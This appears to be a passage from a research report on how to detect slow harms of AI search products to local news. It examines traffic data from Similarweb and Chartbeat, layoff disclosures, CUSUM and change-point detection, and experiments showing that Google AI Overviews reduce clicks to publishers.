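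Any percentage change also depends on its baseline. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reported that Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but by 21 percent from May 2023 to November 2025. Together, these figures imply that traffic rose by almost a fifth between May 2023 and November 2024. A publisher could accurately quote the larger fall, and Google the smaller one. Analysts have less room to choose a convenient baseline if they fix it before seeing the results and average over several earlier years.

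### What the traffic figures measure

Traffic is probably the best-documented link in the newspaper path, but most of the widely quoted figures come from two companies. Similarweb estimates website visits from samples of people's browsing and other data. Chartbeat counts page views with software that publishers install on their own sites.

A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) and an analysis for the trade publication Press Gazette, *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026), both use Similarweb data. Chartbeat published some of its own results in *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*. A more recent figure, a 40 percent fall in visits from Google Search, comes from Chartbeat's annual playbook for publishers. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported it in September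 and *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) repeated it in October, but these and any other stories that repeat the figure all rely on the same measurement.

| What fell | Period | Change | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to top US news sites | Nov 2024 – Aug 2026 | −30% | Similarweb |
| Visits to the 50 biggest US news sites | July 2024 – July 2026 | −37% | Similarweb |
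| Visits to the same 50 sites | July 2023 – July 2026 | −22% | Similarweb |
| Search visits to the same 50 sites | July 2024 – July 2026 | −42% | Similarweb |
| Page views from Google Search | Dec 2024 – Dec 2025 | −34% | Chartbeat |
| Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 – July 2026 | −40% | Chartbeat |
| All page views, weekly average | 2024 – 2025 | −6% | Chartbeat |

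Flynn and Fischer's chart shows a drop from about 68 million visits to 47.6 million. These figures are probably averages per site. They can't be monthly totals for the whole group, because Tobitt puts The New York Times alone at 406 million visits in July 2026. The chart peaks in November 2024, the month of a presidential election, when many more people than usual were reading the news.

Press Gazette's two-year comparison also starts from a busy month, July 2024, when a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. The three-year comparison starts from a calmer month, July 2023, but it spans a change in Similarweb's data model. According to Media Confidential (2024), a media blog, Similarweb updated the model in June 2024, which moved CNN ahead of The New York Times. The new model may account for some of the 23 percent rise in visits to the 50 sites between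 July 2023 and July 2024, unless Similarweb also recalculated the earlier months. If it did not, and the new model gives higher counts than the old one, the true three-year fall is larger than 22 percent.

Tobitt also notes that the 50 sites are the biggest as of July 2026, so the totals leave out sites that shrank enough to leave the list but include newcomers that grew onto it. Substack, whose visits rose by 179 percent in three years, counts as one of the ten biggest news sites, although it also hosts newsletters about other subjects. Choosing sites by their current size and counting Substack as a news site both make the decline look smaller.

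The harder problem is that visits from sources other than search also fell, by roughly 35 percent. This estimate applies search's average share of the 50 sites' traffic, which was 32 percent in July 2024 and 30 percent in July 2026, to the total visits. An AI answer on a results page can't directly divert readers who used to type in the newspaper's address. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that direct visits and searches for publishers by name had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. The Press Gazette figures fit that view fairly well.

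Chartbeat's figures don't fit Similarweb's result well. Chartbeat's customers lost a third of their page views from Google Search in a year, but only 6 percent of page views overall, and most other sources held steady. Some of the difference arises because Chartbeat counts page views and Similarweb counts visits. Clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38 percent of page views in 2024 to 41 percent in late 2025, so page views that began outside the site fell by roughly 10 percent, which still isn't close to Similarweb's result. The two companies also cover different periods and different sites. Similarweb's list consists of the biggest sites in one country, while Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* draws on more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries. Both datasets show a large fall in search traffic, but they differ on whether search was the exception or part of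 a general decline, which affects how much of the loss could be due to AI answers.

Shares of traffic can be even more misleading than totals, because search's share can hold steady while visits from all sources fall. At Press Gazette's 50 sites, search visits fell by 42 percent while search's share of traffic barely moved. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* covers an analysis of 565 US and UK news sites in which search's share of referrals rose from 15.5 percent in January 2019 to 19 percent in July 2025, but that rise does not show that search sent more readers. The 19 percent also included Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on people's phones, which has declined more slowly than search. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, likewise warns that a lower share does not by itself show that search sent fewer readers.

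For local news, the size of the site probably matters more than any of these averages. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which also uses Chartbeat's data, reports that visits from search fell over two years by 60 percent at small publishers, 47 percent at medium ones and 22 percent at large ones. "Small" means 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, which would describe many local papers. But Chartbeat lists the same three percentages directly below its one-year figures, without mentioning a two-year period. A 22 percent fall at large sites, which presumably supply most of the page views, is also hard to reconcile with a 34 percent fall overall, so the company probably calculated the two figures differently. The ranking by size is safer to use than the exact percentages.

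The two companies agree that chatbots such as ChatGPT send publishers very few readers. Referrals from chatbots account for less than 1 percent of page views at Chartbeat's customers and 0.4 percent of visits at Press Gazette's 50 sites. Because the two methods are so different, this is one of the more reliable findings about AI and news traffic.

### From lost visits to lost reporters

On December 2, 2026, Business Insider told employees it would cut about 25 percent of its staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*, drew on Reuters' report of the chief executive's memo and noted that the company had already cut 21 percent in May 2025. Without any hiring or other cuts, the two rounds would reduce a staff of 100 to about 59. But Katz (2026), in *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*, counted two earlier rounds in 2026.

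A staff cut measures lost reporting more directly than a fall in traffic does, but this one is still an imprecise measure. *Business Insider Cuts a Quarter of Its Staff* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company said the newsroom would lose a smaller share than other departments but declined to give figures for each. So 25 percent overstates the loss of journalists by an unknown amount. The yearbooks used in the Craigslist study were better in this respect.

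The table below gives one indicator for each link of the newspaper path.

| Link | Indicator and source | Latest value | Publication delay | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Share of searches with an AI answer (Google) | Google holds the full figure; all US users have had AI Overviews since May 2024 | Depends on Google | Outsiders' samples may not match what people really search for |
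| Changed behaviour | Visits from Google Search (Chartbeat) | −40% in the year to July 2026 | About two months | Covers only Chartbeat's customers |
| Lost revenue | Paid digital subscribers (McClatchy executives) | −17% in a year | Weeks, if someone reports it | One company; prices and cost-cutting also affect it |
| Lost institutional capacity | Staff cuts (Business Insider) | −25% in December 2026 | None | Mixes journalists with other staff |
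| Weaker public function | US counties with no local news source (Medill) | 238, up 26 in a year | Up to a year | Misses papers that stay open but stop covering the council |
| Public outcome | Interest on local government bonds (Gao and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.11 points higher after a closure | About five years | Economic trouble also raises it |

The table has a value for most of the links, but the values come from different publishers. Chartbeat has customers all over the world, McClatchy owns American dailies, and Business Insider is a national site that never covered county boards. Nobody could use these values to show that the papers that lost search visits were the ones that later cut reporters. Showing this would require following the same few hundred local papers through every link, starting with their search traffic before May 2024.

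The indicator closest to the harm in Bell would be the share of council meetings that a reporter attends. Nobody seems to count this regularly, but a town clerk who already records which council members are present could easily record whether a reporter is there too.

### Why stated causes mislead

Companies' stated reasons for cutting jobs are poor evidence of the actual causes, though they are easier to collect. In a memo published in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), Business Insider's chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social platforms had become less reliable sources of traffic and that "AI answers more and more questions directly." He did not indicate how much each factor mattered, and social platforms may send fewer readers for reasons unrelated to AI. Much of the memo describes a new strategy built around well-known journalists, a premium subscription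 and events. Baesler had taken over in June, and new chief executives often reorganise a company regardless of its traffic.

His predecessor, Barbara Peng, had made a more informative remark. According to Stanciuc, Peng warned at the time of the 2025 layoffs that 70 percent of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. That makes it plausible that a large fall in visits would lead to cuts, though it doesn't show how much of the fall came from AI.

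Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs in their answers. Blaming AI lets executives present layoffs as a response to outside forces or as a sign of modern management, but those who expect anger from staff or customers may prefer not to mention AI.

New York State requires employers to give notice of large layoffs, usually 90 days ahead, and since 2025 the notice form has included a mandatory checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, no company reported AI as a reason in the first year, to about March 2026. The publication concludes that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies were not admitting it.

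Across the US, by contrast, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025. These figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The period only partly overlaps with New York's, but it is hard to believe that the true number in New York was zero. Employers may be more willing to cite AI in public statements, which may please investors, than on a state form, where doing so mostly invites questions.

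The national count is not very reliable either. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told Giella that AI was "back in a big way in November after three quiet months." AI is unlikely to have stopped replacing workers from August to October, so companies' explanations probably vary more from month to month than the technology's effects do.

WARN notices would miss much of the harm even if every employer answered honestly. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) says that a layoff counts as a mass layoff if it affects 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's workforce. A newspaper that lays off its council reporter therefore doesn't have to file a notice, and neither does a software firm that hires fewer beginners. The question also suits a company that automates its own work better than one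 that loses customers to another company's AI. A publisher whose readers now get their answers from a search engine could reasonably leave the box blank, because it hasn't automated any of its own work.

Other laws are on the way. California's governor signed a law on September 30, 2026 requiring extra disclosure when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, but it leaves the size thresholds unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that might require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call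 for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Annual reports from employers could capture slow changes that layoff notices miss. They would be most useful if employers reported facts they know, such as how many people they employ in each occupation, how many of those people are new, and which AI products they use. Economists could then estimate AI's effect on hiring by comparing employers. Most employers don't know how many people they would have hired without AI, so asking them to estimate the effect would produce guesses.

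### Harms without an incident

Incident databases are another source of data on harm from AI. They collect reports of particular events, such as a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that civil-society groups have built several from public sources, and that these databases have helped people quantify AI harms.

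An incident has a date, a system that did something wrong, and usually a victim. But in the newspaper example, for years there are only lost clicks, which cost the paper perhaps a cent each. The first event anyone might report is the layoff of the council reporter, which by then has many possible causes. The EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents has the same limitation.

Medicine has a similar problem. Suppose a drug raises the heart attack rate from 10 in a thousand patients to 11 (invented figures). No doctor can tell which of the 11 would have stayed well without the drug, so case reports will not reveal the effect, but comparing rates in large groups can. The US Food and Drug Administration uses both population-wide monitoring and individual doctors' observations, and Stein and colleagues suggest that people monitoring AI could learn from this approach.

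Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, make the same point about AI outputs. They imagine a writing assistant that several teams in an organisation use. Each team finds the assistant's text helpful, and only someone who looks across all the teams over time notices that they are producing nearly identical narratives. Skumanich and Kim propose tracking patterns such as sudden jumps in output volume or heavy reuse of the same text. That would help detect harms that are visible in what the AI produces, but it would do little to detect the newspaper's losses, which occur on its own site and in its own accounts.

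Incident databases may also become less complete as local news declines. They depend on public reports, so a region with fewer journalists will tend to have fewer recorded incidents, even if AI is causing no less harm there.

### Who holds the data

Different organisations hold different pieces of the evidence that would show a slow harm. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link three kinds of information: which companies and industries adopt AI models, how people use the resulting products, and the effects on society. Each kind is of limited use alone. For example, a developer may know that millions of people ask its model about the news without knowing that a newspaper in Illinois has closed.

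Search companies have the most direct evidence of how AI affects news. Google can see when an AI Overview appeared above a link and whether the user clicked the link. Outsiders can run searches themselves, but Abu-Fadel reports that identical questions to AI systems can produce different answers and citations, so a researcher has to ask each one many times. Shelby Blackley, who runs search strategy at the sports site The Athletic, complained of "such little data across the industry."

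The EU has created a legal route to such data. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections and to media pluralism, so a study of AI answers and news should qualify. The procedure opened in October 2025. It doesn't cover research on risks elsewhere, such as a study of county boards in Illinois. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers also have to specify the data they want without having seen the databases. In the UK, Google must give publishers data on how users engage with their content.

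Browsing panels, like the data Similarweb sells, are easier to obtain. They cover many sites at once, including those of companies that would not volunteer their figures. But the provider decides how to turn a sample into an estimate, and a change in method like the one in June 2024 can alter a ranking overnight. Payroll firms have similar data on jobs, including whom their clients employ and what those workers are paid, within weeks. A team at Stanford uses such records for a public dashboard on young workers in jobs exposed to AI. However, the payroll firm can withdraw access, and its clients may not resemble other employers.

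AI developers have data on how people use their models, and some publish part of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released its Economic Index since February 2025. It sorts anonymised conversations by the kind of work involved, and later editions compare countries and US states. These reports can show that people use Claude heavily for programming, but not whether a company hired fewer programmers as a result. They also cover only one developer's products, and that developer chooses what to release.

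Stein and colleagues list data that governments could request from all developers and the companies that host their models. The list includes how much the models are used in each industry and region, and for what purposes, such as screening job applications. Regional figures would be especially valuable for detecting slow harms, because researchers need them to compare areas of heavy and light use when a product launches everywhere at once.

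They also describe the obstacles. Users expect their conversations to be private, though totals by region and industry reveal little about any one person. Companies may object that these totals would show competitors gaps in the market. And anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no company can count its use.

Statistical offices are slower, but they can ask everyone the same question for decades. The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives regular aggregated data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys under a 2017 law. Stein and colleagues suggest both as models for AI. They note that voluntary arrangements are less burdensome and more flexible, but that the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data. A statistical office could, for instance, collect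 each search engine's monthly total of clicks to local news sites, split by whether the page showed an AI answer. The search engine would not have to reveal anything about a particular user or news site.

### Official monitoring so far

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence on a system's use and effects after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied the practice in a March 2026 report. According to a summary in Issues in Science and Technology, NIST found that tests before release have become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring afterwards remains underdeveloped and receives far less money and attention. It also found that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage.

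NIST divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The first five mostly concern the system itself, the people using it, or the rules that apply to it. A newspaper's loss of a reporter would fall under large-scale impacts. The category is useful because it makes someone responsible for asking about such effects, but it doesn't specify what to count.

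Financial regulators have gone further. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the major economies, published a report on monitoring AI in finance. It discusses indicators for specific weaknesses that AI might create, including the dependence of many banks on the same few suppliers. Supervisors can measure that dependence before any supplier fails, so it is a leading indicator, which local news lacks. The board also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, and that data gaps and inconsistent definitions made comparison difficult.

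The banking precedent applies only partly to local news. Banks answer to supervisors who can demand their records, but newspapers do not, and many editors would refuse to give a government agency a list of who covers what. Indicators for local news will probably have to come from search companies, public meeting records and universities.

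## Telling a lasting change from noise

Every indicator moves from month to month for reasons unrelated to lasting harm. A newspaper's site gets more visits during an election and fewer in August. Anyone who watches the figures needs a rule for how large a fall must be, or how long it must last, before they report it.

Such a rule can raise a false alarm from noise or be slow to detect a real change. The time between the start of a change and the alarm is the detection delay. A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The usual approach, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), is to set a tolerable number of false alarms and then look for the fastest test within that limit. For local news, a false alarm might send grants to newspapers that were never in trouble, and a late alarm might come after the council reporter has left.

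### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a test for factories that needed to notice when a production process had slipped out of adjustment. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls until there are too many to put down to chance. To watch for a fall, the analyst updates a running total *S* each month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + baseline − x(t) − k)

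Here *x*(*t*) is the month's value and *k* is a small allowance. Each month, the analyst takes the shortfall below the baseline, subtracts *k* and adds the result to the running total, *S*. If *S* would drop below zero, the analyst resets it to zero so that a run of good months can't hide a later fall. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

The usual choice for *k* is half the fall one wants to catch. For example, an invented index of visits to local news sites has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical distance of a month from the mean) of 5. To catch a fall of 5 points, *k* is set to 2.5 and *h* to 25. Each month then adds 97.5 − *x* to the total. The mean drops to 95 in month 4.

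| Month | Index | 97.5 − index | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 103 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 101 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 92 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 94 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 90 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 101 | −3.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 93 | 4.5 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 97 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 11 | 91 | 6.5 | 23.0 |
| 12 | 98 | −0.5 | 22.5 |
| 13 | 93 | 4.5 | 27.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the tenth month of lower traffic, although no single month looked alarming and traffic in month 8 was above the old average. The total was last zero in month 3, which suggests that the fall began in month 4. An estimate of the new level is 100 − 2.5 − 27/10 = 94.8, where 10 is the number of months since the total was last zero.

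A simpler rule raises the alarm whenever one month's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, that rule takes 44 months on average to detect a fall of one standard deviation, which is 5 points here. CUSUM takes about 10 months. The simpler rule is slightly faster for a fall of 15 points, so factories often use both.

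The software company SAS publishes tables of average delays and of average times between false alarms. Converted to the units of the example, with *k* still at 2.5, they give these figures:

| Alarm limit *h* | Average time between false alarms | Delay for a 5-point fall | Delay for a 2.5-point fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 years | 6 months | 17 months |
| 20 | 28 years | 8 months | 27 months |
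| 25 | 78 years | 10 months | 38 months |
| 30 | 213 years | 12 months | 51 months |

Raising the limit by 5 points delays detection of the larger fall by two months and makes false alarms about three times rarer. That is a good tradeoff for the larger fall, but a worse one for the smaller fall. The 78 years between false alarms is only an average, and the chance of one in the first ten years is still about one in eight.

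A cleverer test probably would not do much better. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a proof by the statistician Gary Lorden that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. But the proof assumes that we know how the data behave before and after the change, and that the change is sudden, whereas a slow harm may build up gradually. If the index fell by 0.1 points each month, the total would not start to climb steadily for about two years. Without noise, the alarm would come after nearly four years, and noise would probably make it come somewhat sooner.

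### What real data do to these figures

The tables give delay in observations. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that a delay of 60 samples is two months for daily data but one second for an instrument that takes 60 readings a second. If a yearly indicator is as noisy, relative to the size of the fall, as the monthly index above, the same test takes about ten years. For split-ticket voting in presidential elections, which are four years apart, it would take about forty years.

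Yearly averages are usually less noisy than monthly figures, though. If the 12 months vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 1.4 points, so the test detects a 5-point fall in two or three years. Averaging doesn't help when there is only one count a year, as with the staff lists in the Craigslist study.

Seasonal patterns can set off the alarm without any lasting change. If visits are always 8 points low from June to August, one ordinary summer adds 16.5 points to *S*, two-thirds of the way to the limit. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone pollution researchers, recommends removing seasonal patterns before looking for breaks. For news, this would remove the summer drop but not the effect of presidential elections, which come every four years.

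Serial correlation, the tendency of a bad month to follow another bad month, is a bigger problem. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, the time between false alarms in the example falls from 78 years to about five, by a rough calculation. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the longest public record of surface temperatures, warns that analysts who ignore positive correlation risk finding spurious shifts. CUSUM also has trouble detecting real shifts in correlated data, according to *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019).

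*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) discusses one remedy, which is to predict each value from earlier ones and run the test on the prediction errors. These errors are no longer correlated, but after a fall the predictions soon adapt to the lower level. With a correlation of 0.5, a 5-point fall produces an error of 5 points in the first month and only 2.5 points in each month after that. According to SAS's tables, even a test tuned to the smaller error would need about two years to detect a fall that previously took ten months to detect.

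Some series also drift for years at a time and then drift back, which can look just like several lasting breaks. *Changepoint Detection* could tell the two apart in the temperature record because that record covers centuries, far longer than any record of web traffic.

Watching more indicators, or running more tests on each, produces more false alarms. In the example, testing for both rises and falls gives one every 39 years (465 months, the figure textbooks tend to quote) instead of every 78. Twenty independent indicators, each tested only for a fall, would give one about every four years. Raising *h* to 30 would lengthen that to more than ten years. With one index for each of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States, even one false alarm per index every 78 years adds up to about three a month. Real indicators also move together, so an unusually quiet month for news could set off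 dozens of false alarms at once.

### Thirty news sites

Online news traffic has nearly all of these problems. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) looked for lasting changes in daily visits to 30 large news sites. It used change-point detection, which analyzes a finished series, whereas CUSUM is designed to run as the data arrive.

They first removed the regular weekly and yearly patterns. The PELT algorithm then divided the series into stretches, each with its own average, and chose the break dates that minimized the sum of squared distances from those averages plus a penalty for each break. The penalty is needed because extra breaks always make the fit closer. Suppose an index stands at 100 for twelve months and at 95 for the next twelve. One break reduces the sum of squared distances from 150 to zero, so PELT reports it if the penalty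 is less than 150. The penalty serves the same purpose as *h* in CUSUM.

Two versions of the study give different dates for the breaks in traffic. The February 2026 version used Similarweb's estimates from October 2022 to July 2025 and found major breaks in April 2023, November 2023 and August 2024. The April 2026 version has breaks in February, April, June and September 2022, and a lasting drop in January 2023. The day counts in its tables imply that its series ended around the start of May 2024, too early to include the August break. But both series cover all of 2023, and the dates of the fall in traffic that year still differ. This is a good reason not to read much into a close match between a detected break and a product launch.

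Change point detection methods may find more false breaks in longer series because there are more places to put one. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) suggests this as a reason why series length was the best predictor of the methods' accuracy.

The later version of the news study also checked each break with a regression that lets each day's traffic depend on the previous day's. PELT's least-squares fit ignores this dependence, although the day-to-day correlation before the breaks was between 0.30 and 0.81. In the regression, the breaks of February and April 2022 showed no significant change in level, so they may well have been spurious.

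The January 2023 drop was still present in the regression, which estimates an immediate fall of 2.2 percent. Because about 72 percent of any gap carries over to the next day, the gap grows to nearly 8 percent if traffic was at its normal level beforehand. Zhao and Berman ran the same regression at four random dates and found no significant fall. This is somewhat reassuring, but PELT had selected January 2023 because traffic changed then, so an ordinary test at that date will tend to overstate the evidence for a drop. A fairer check would be to run the whole search on simulated traffic with no breaks and measure how large a drop it typically finds.

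ChatGPT was less than two months old in January 2023. Traffic had also risen to a higher level in September 2022, before an autumn with the US midterm elections and the men's football World Cup, and the 30 sites include ESPN and Fox Sports. Some of the January drop could therefore be the end of a busy period. Estimates from Semrush, another company that measures web traffic, show that the decline before May 2024 was mostly in direct visits, while visits from search held fairly steady. AI Overviews can't have caused that decline, because Google had not yet launched them in its main search results.

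Both kinds of visits fell after May 2024, the month AI Overviews arrived. A break in August 2024 could reflect AI Overviews, Google's change that month to how it ranks search results, the end of a busy July, or Similarweb's new data model. Better change-point software wouldn't separate these causes, because the method gives only a date and uses no comparison group.

The February version did compare news sites with one other group, the 100 biggest retail sites. News traffic was about 13.2 percent lower relative to retail traffic in the six months after the August break than in the six months before. But the later six months included the Christmas shopping season, which would exaggerate the relative fall in news traffic, and a presidential election, which would hide some of it. That version also attributed most of the fall to fewer direct visits.

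### When publishers respond

From the middle of 2023, many publishers asked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away from their sites. A site makes this request in a public file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Of the 30 sites, 24 eventually blocked at least some AI crawlers. They did so at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had blocked crawlers with sites that had not yet done so or never did. They ended the main comparison before May 2024 to exclude any effect of AI Overviews.

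In the six weeks after blocking, visits were about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

| Source of data | Who it counts | Estimated change | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarweb | Visitors worldwide, perhaps including bots | −7.4% | −14.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Visitors worldwide, with an attempt to remove bots | −6.9% | −14.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | A panel of US households, on desktop computers | −6.5% | −15.0% to +2.1% |

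Comscore's figure matters most because it tracks human visits, and advertisers lose nothing when a crawler is blocked. It is also the least certain, and is consistent with anything from a severe loss to a small gain. A different method applied to the same panel gives a fall of only 1.9 percent. The Similarweb and Semrush estimates stay negative over a longer period, but after about 20 weeks they are no longer distinguishable from zero. Sites ranked 101st to 500th showed no sign of a fall, so the 7 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen to a small local paper.

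Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting its site. Six weeks seems fast for that effect, because blocking doesn't undo what a model has already learned from a newspaper's articles, and chatbots sent publishers few readers at the time. But a chatbot that fetches pages to answer a question could lose access immediately.

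The study rules out some other explanations. Recent falls in traffic did not predict which sites would block, and 19 of the 24 made no other change to robots.txt around that time. The other five left their rules for search engines' crawlers unchanged. But a publisher rethinking its dealings with AI companies might also have raised its prices or redesigned its site that month, and those changes would not necessarily appear in robots.txt.

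If blocking crawlers does reduce visits, it complicates detecting harm. Suppose 24 of 30 equally large sites each lose 7 percent of their visits by blocking. The total falls by 5.6 percent. In the invented index above, a lasting fall of that size would set off the alarm in about nine months, even if no reader had switched to a chatbot. An analyst would probably conclude that AI was answering readers' questions for them, when the publishers' own defence had caused the fall. AI would still be an indirect cause, since the publishers were responding to it, but the remedy would be different, because a publisher can unblock a crawler, as some did in 2024.

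Anyone who monitors news traffic should therefore record when each site changes its robots.txt, paywall or design. Changes to robots.txt are easy to track because the HTTP Archive, a public record of how websites are built, keeps old copies of the file.

Publishers changed their pages too. Compared with retail sites, news sites added 68 percent more interactive elements, such as buttons, and 50 percent more advertising and tracking components after November 2022. The tags that mark articles and sections became 31 percent rarer, a drop that would be statistically significant on its own. But Zhao and Berman tested six such measures, and the drop was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

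They found no fall in the share of job postings that were for editorial work, and in some periods the share rose. That is evidence against the idea that large publishers were quickly replacing writers with AI, but it doesn't show that newsroom employment was steady. The number of editorial postings was falling after the pandemic hiring boom, and their share could rise only because postings for other jobs were falling faster. Job postings also don't record layoffs.

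The category also includes content specialists and technical writers, so it could hide a loss of politics editors like the one that followed Craigslist. And the 30 sites are very different from a local paper that covers the town council. They include the video-game site IGN and the celebrity site TMZ, and even the smallest had nearly 200 million visits in 2023.

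## Testing whether AI search summaries reduce website traffic

Traffic to news sites fell after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, but so much else changed around then that the timing alone is weak evidence of the cause. Better evidence comes from comparing what people click on when an Overview appears and when it doesn't.

### Searches with and without an Overview

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) makes the simplest version of this comparison, between result pages with an AI Overview and pages without one. The researchers, from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of the participants' Google searches produced an Overview. Participants clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and in 15 percent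 of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

Google chooses which searches get an Overview, which weakens this comparison. Long searches and those that begin with a question word are more likely to get one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not want to visit a website anyway, so researchers might wrongly blame the Overview for the missing click.

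Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for how often each person tends to click. The odds of a click were still only a little over half as high when an Overview appeared. But they could adjust only for measured differences, and they make no causal claim. They also collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an Overview in the meantime. Misclassifying searches in this way usually makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

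### Hiding Overviews at random

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) got around Google's choice of when to show Overviews by removing them for some people and not others. Their main tool was a Chrome extension that deletes the Overview from a results page and moves the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 percent of participants noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure whether there had been one.

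The economists recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension randomly assigned 396 of them to see Google as usual, 374 to have their Overviews hidden, and 295 to be sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. It then recorded each person's searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

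The extension also recorded each time it hid an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that showed an Overview in one group with searches that would have shown one in the other. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives results from the study's June 2026 revision. An organic click is a click on an unpaid search result.

| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
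| --- | --- | --- |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches that led to no outside website | 73% | 54% |

Before rounding, Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8 percent. They had no measurable effect on clicks on ads.

The extension changed nothing on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, so those searches provide a check on the method. In the April draft of the study, the two groups averaged 0.63 and 0.66 organic clicks on such searches, and chance could easily produce that difference. Sen told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks and that clicks again rose among the people whose Overviews were hidden. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from chance differences between the participants in each group.

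The experiment can also test Pew's simpler method of comparing searches with and without Overviews. In the April draft, among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63. When the extension hid the Overviews, searches that would have shown one averaged 0.61 clicks and the rest averaged 0.66. So the searches Google picks for Overviews would have attracted nearly as many clicks as other searches if the Overviews had not appeared. This suggests Pew's comparison may not have been far wrong, although Google was probably picking a different mix of searches in 2025.

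Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than four in five of them. Hiding one there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search and almost doubled clicks on the first ordinary result, from 0.12 to 0.23. Hiding an Overview lower down made no difference. The experiment doesn't establish that Google could restore the lost clicks by moving Overviews down the page, because Google may place an Overview lower when it expects people to want the links.

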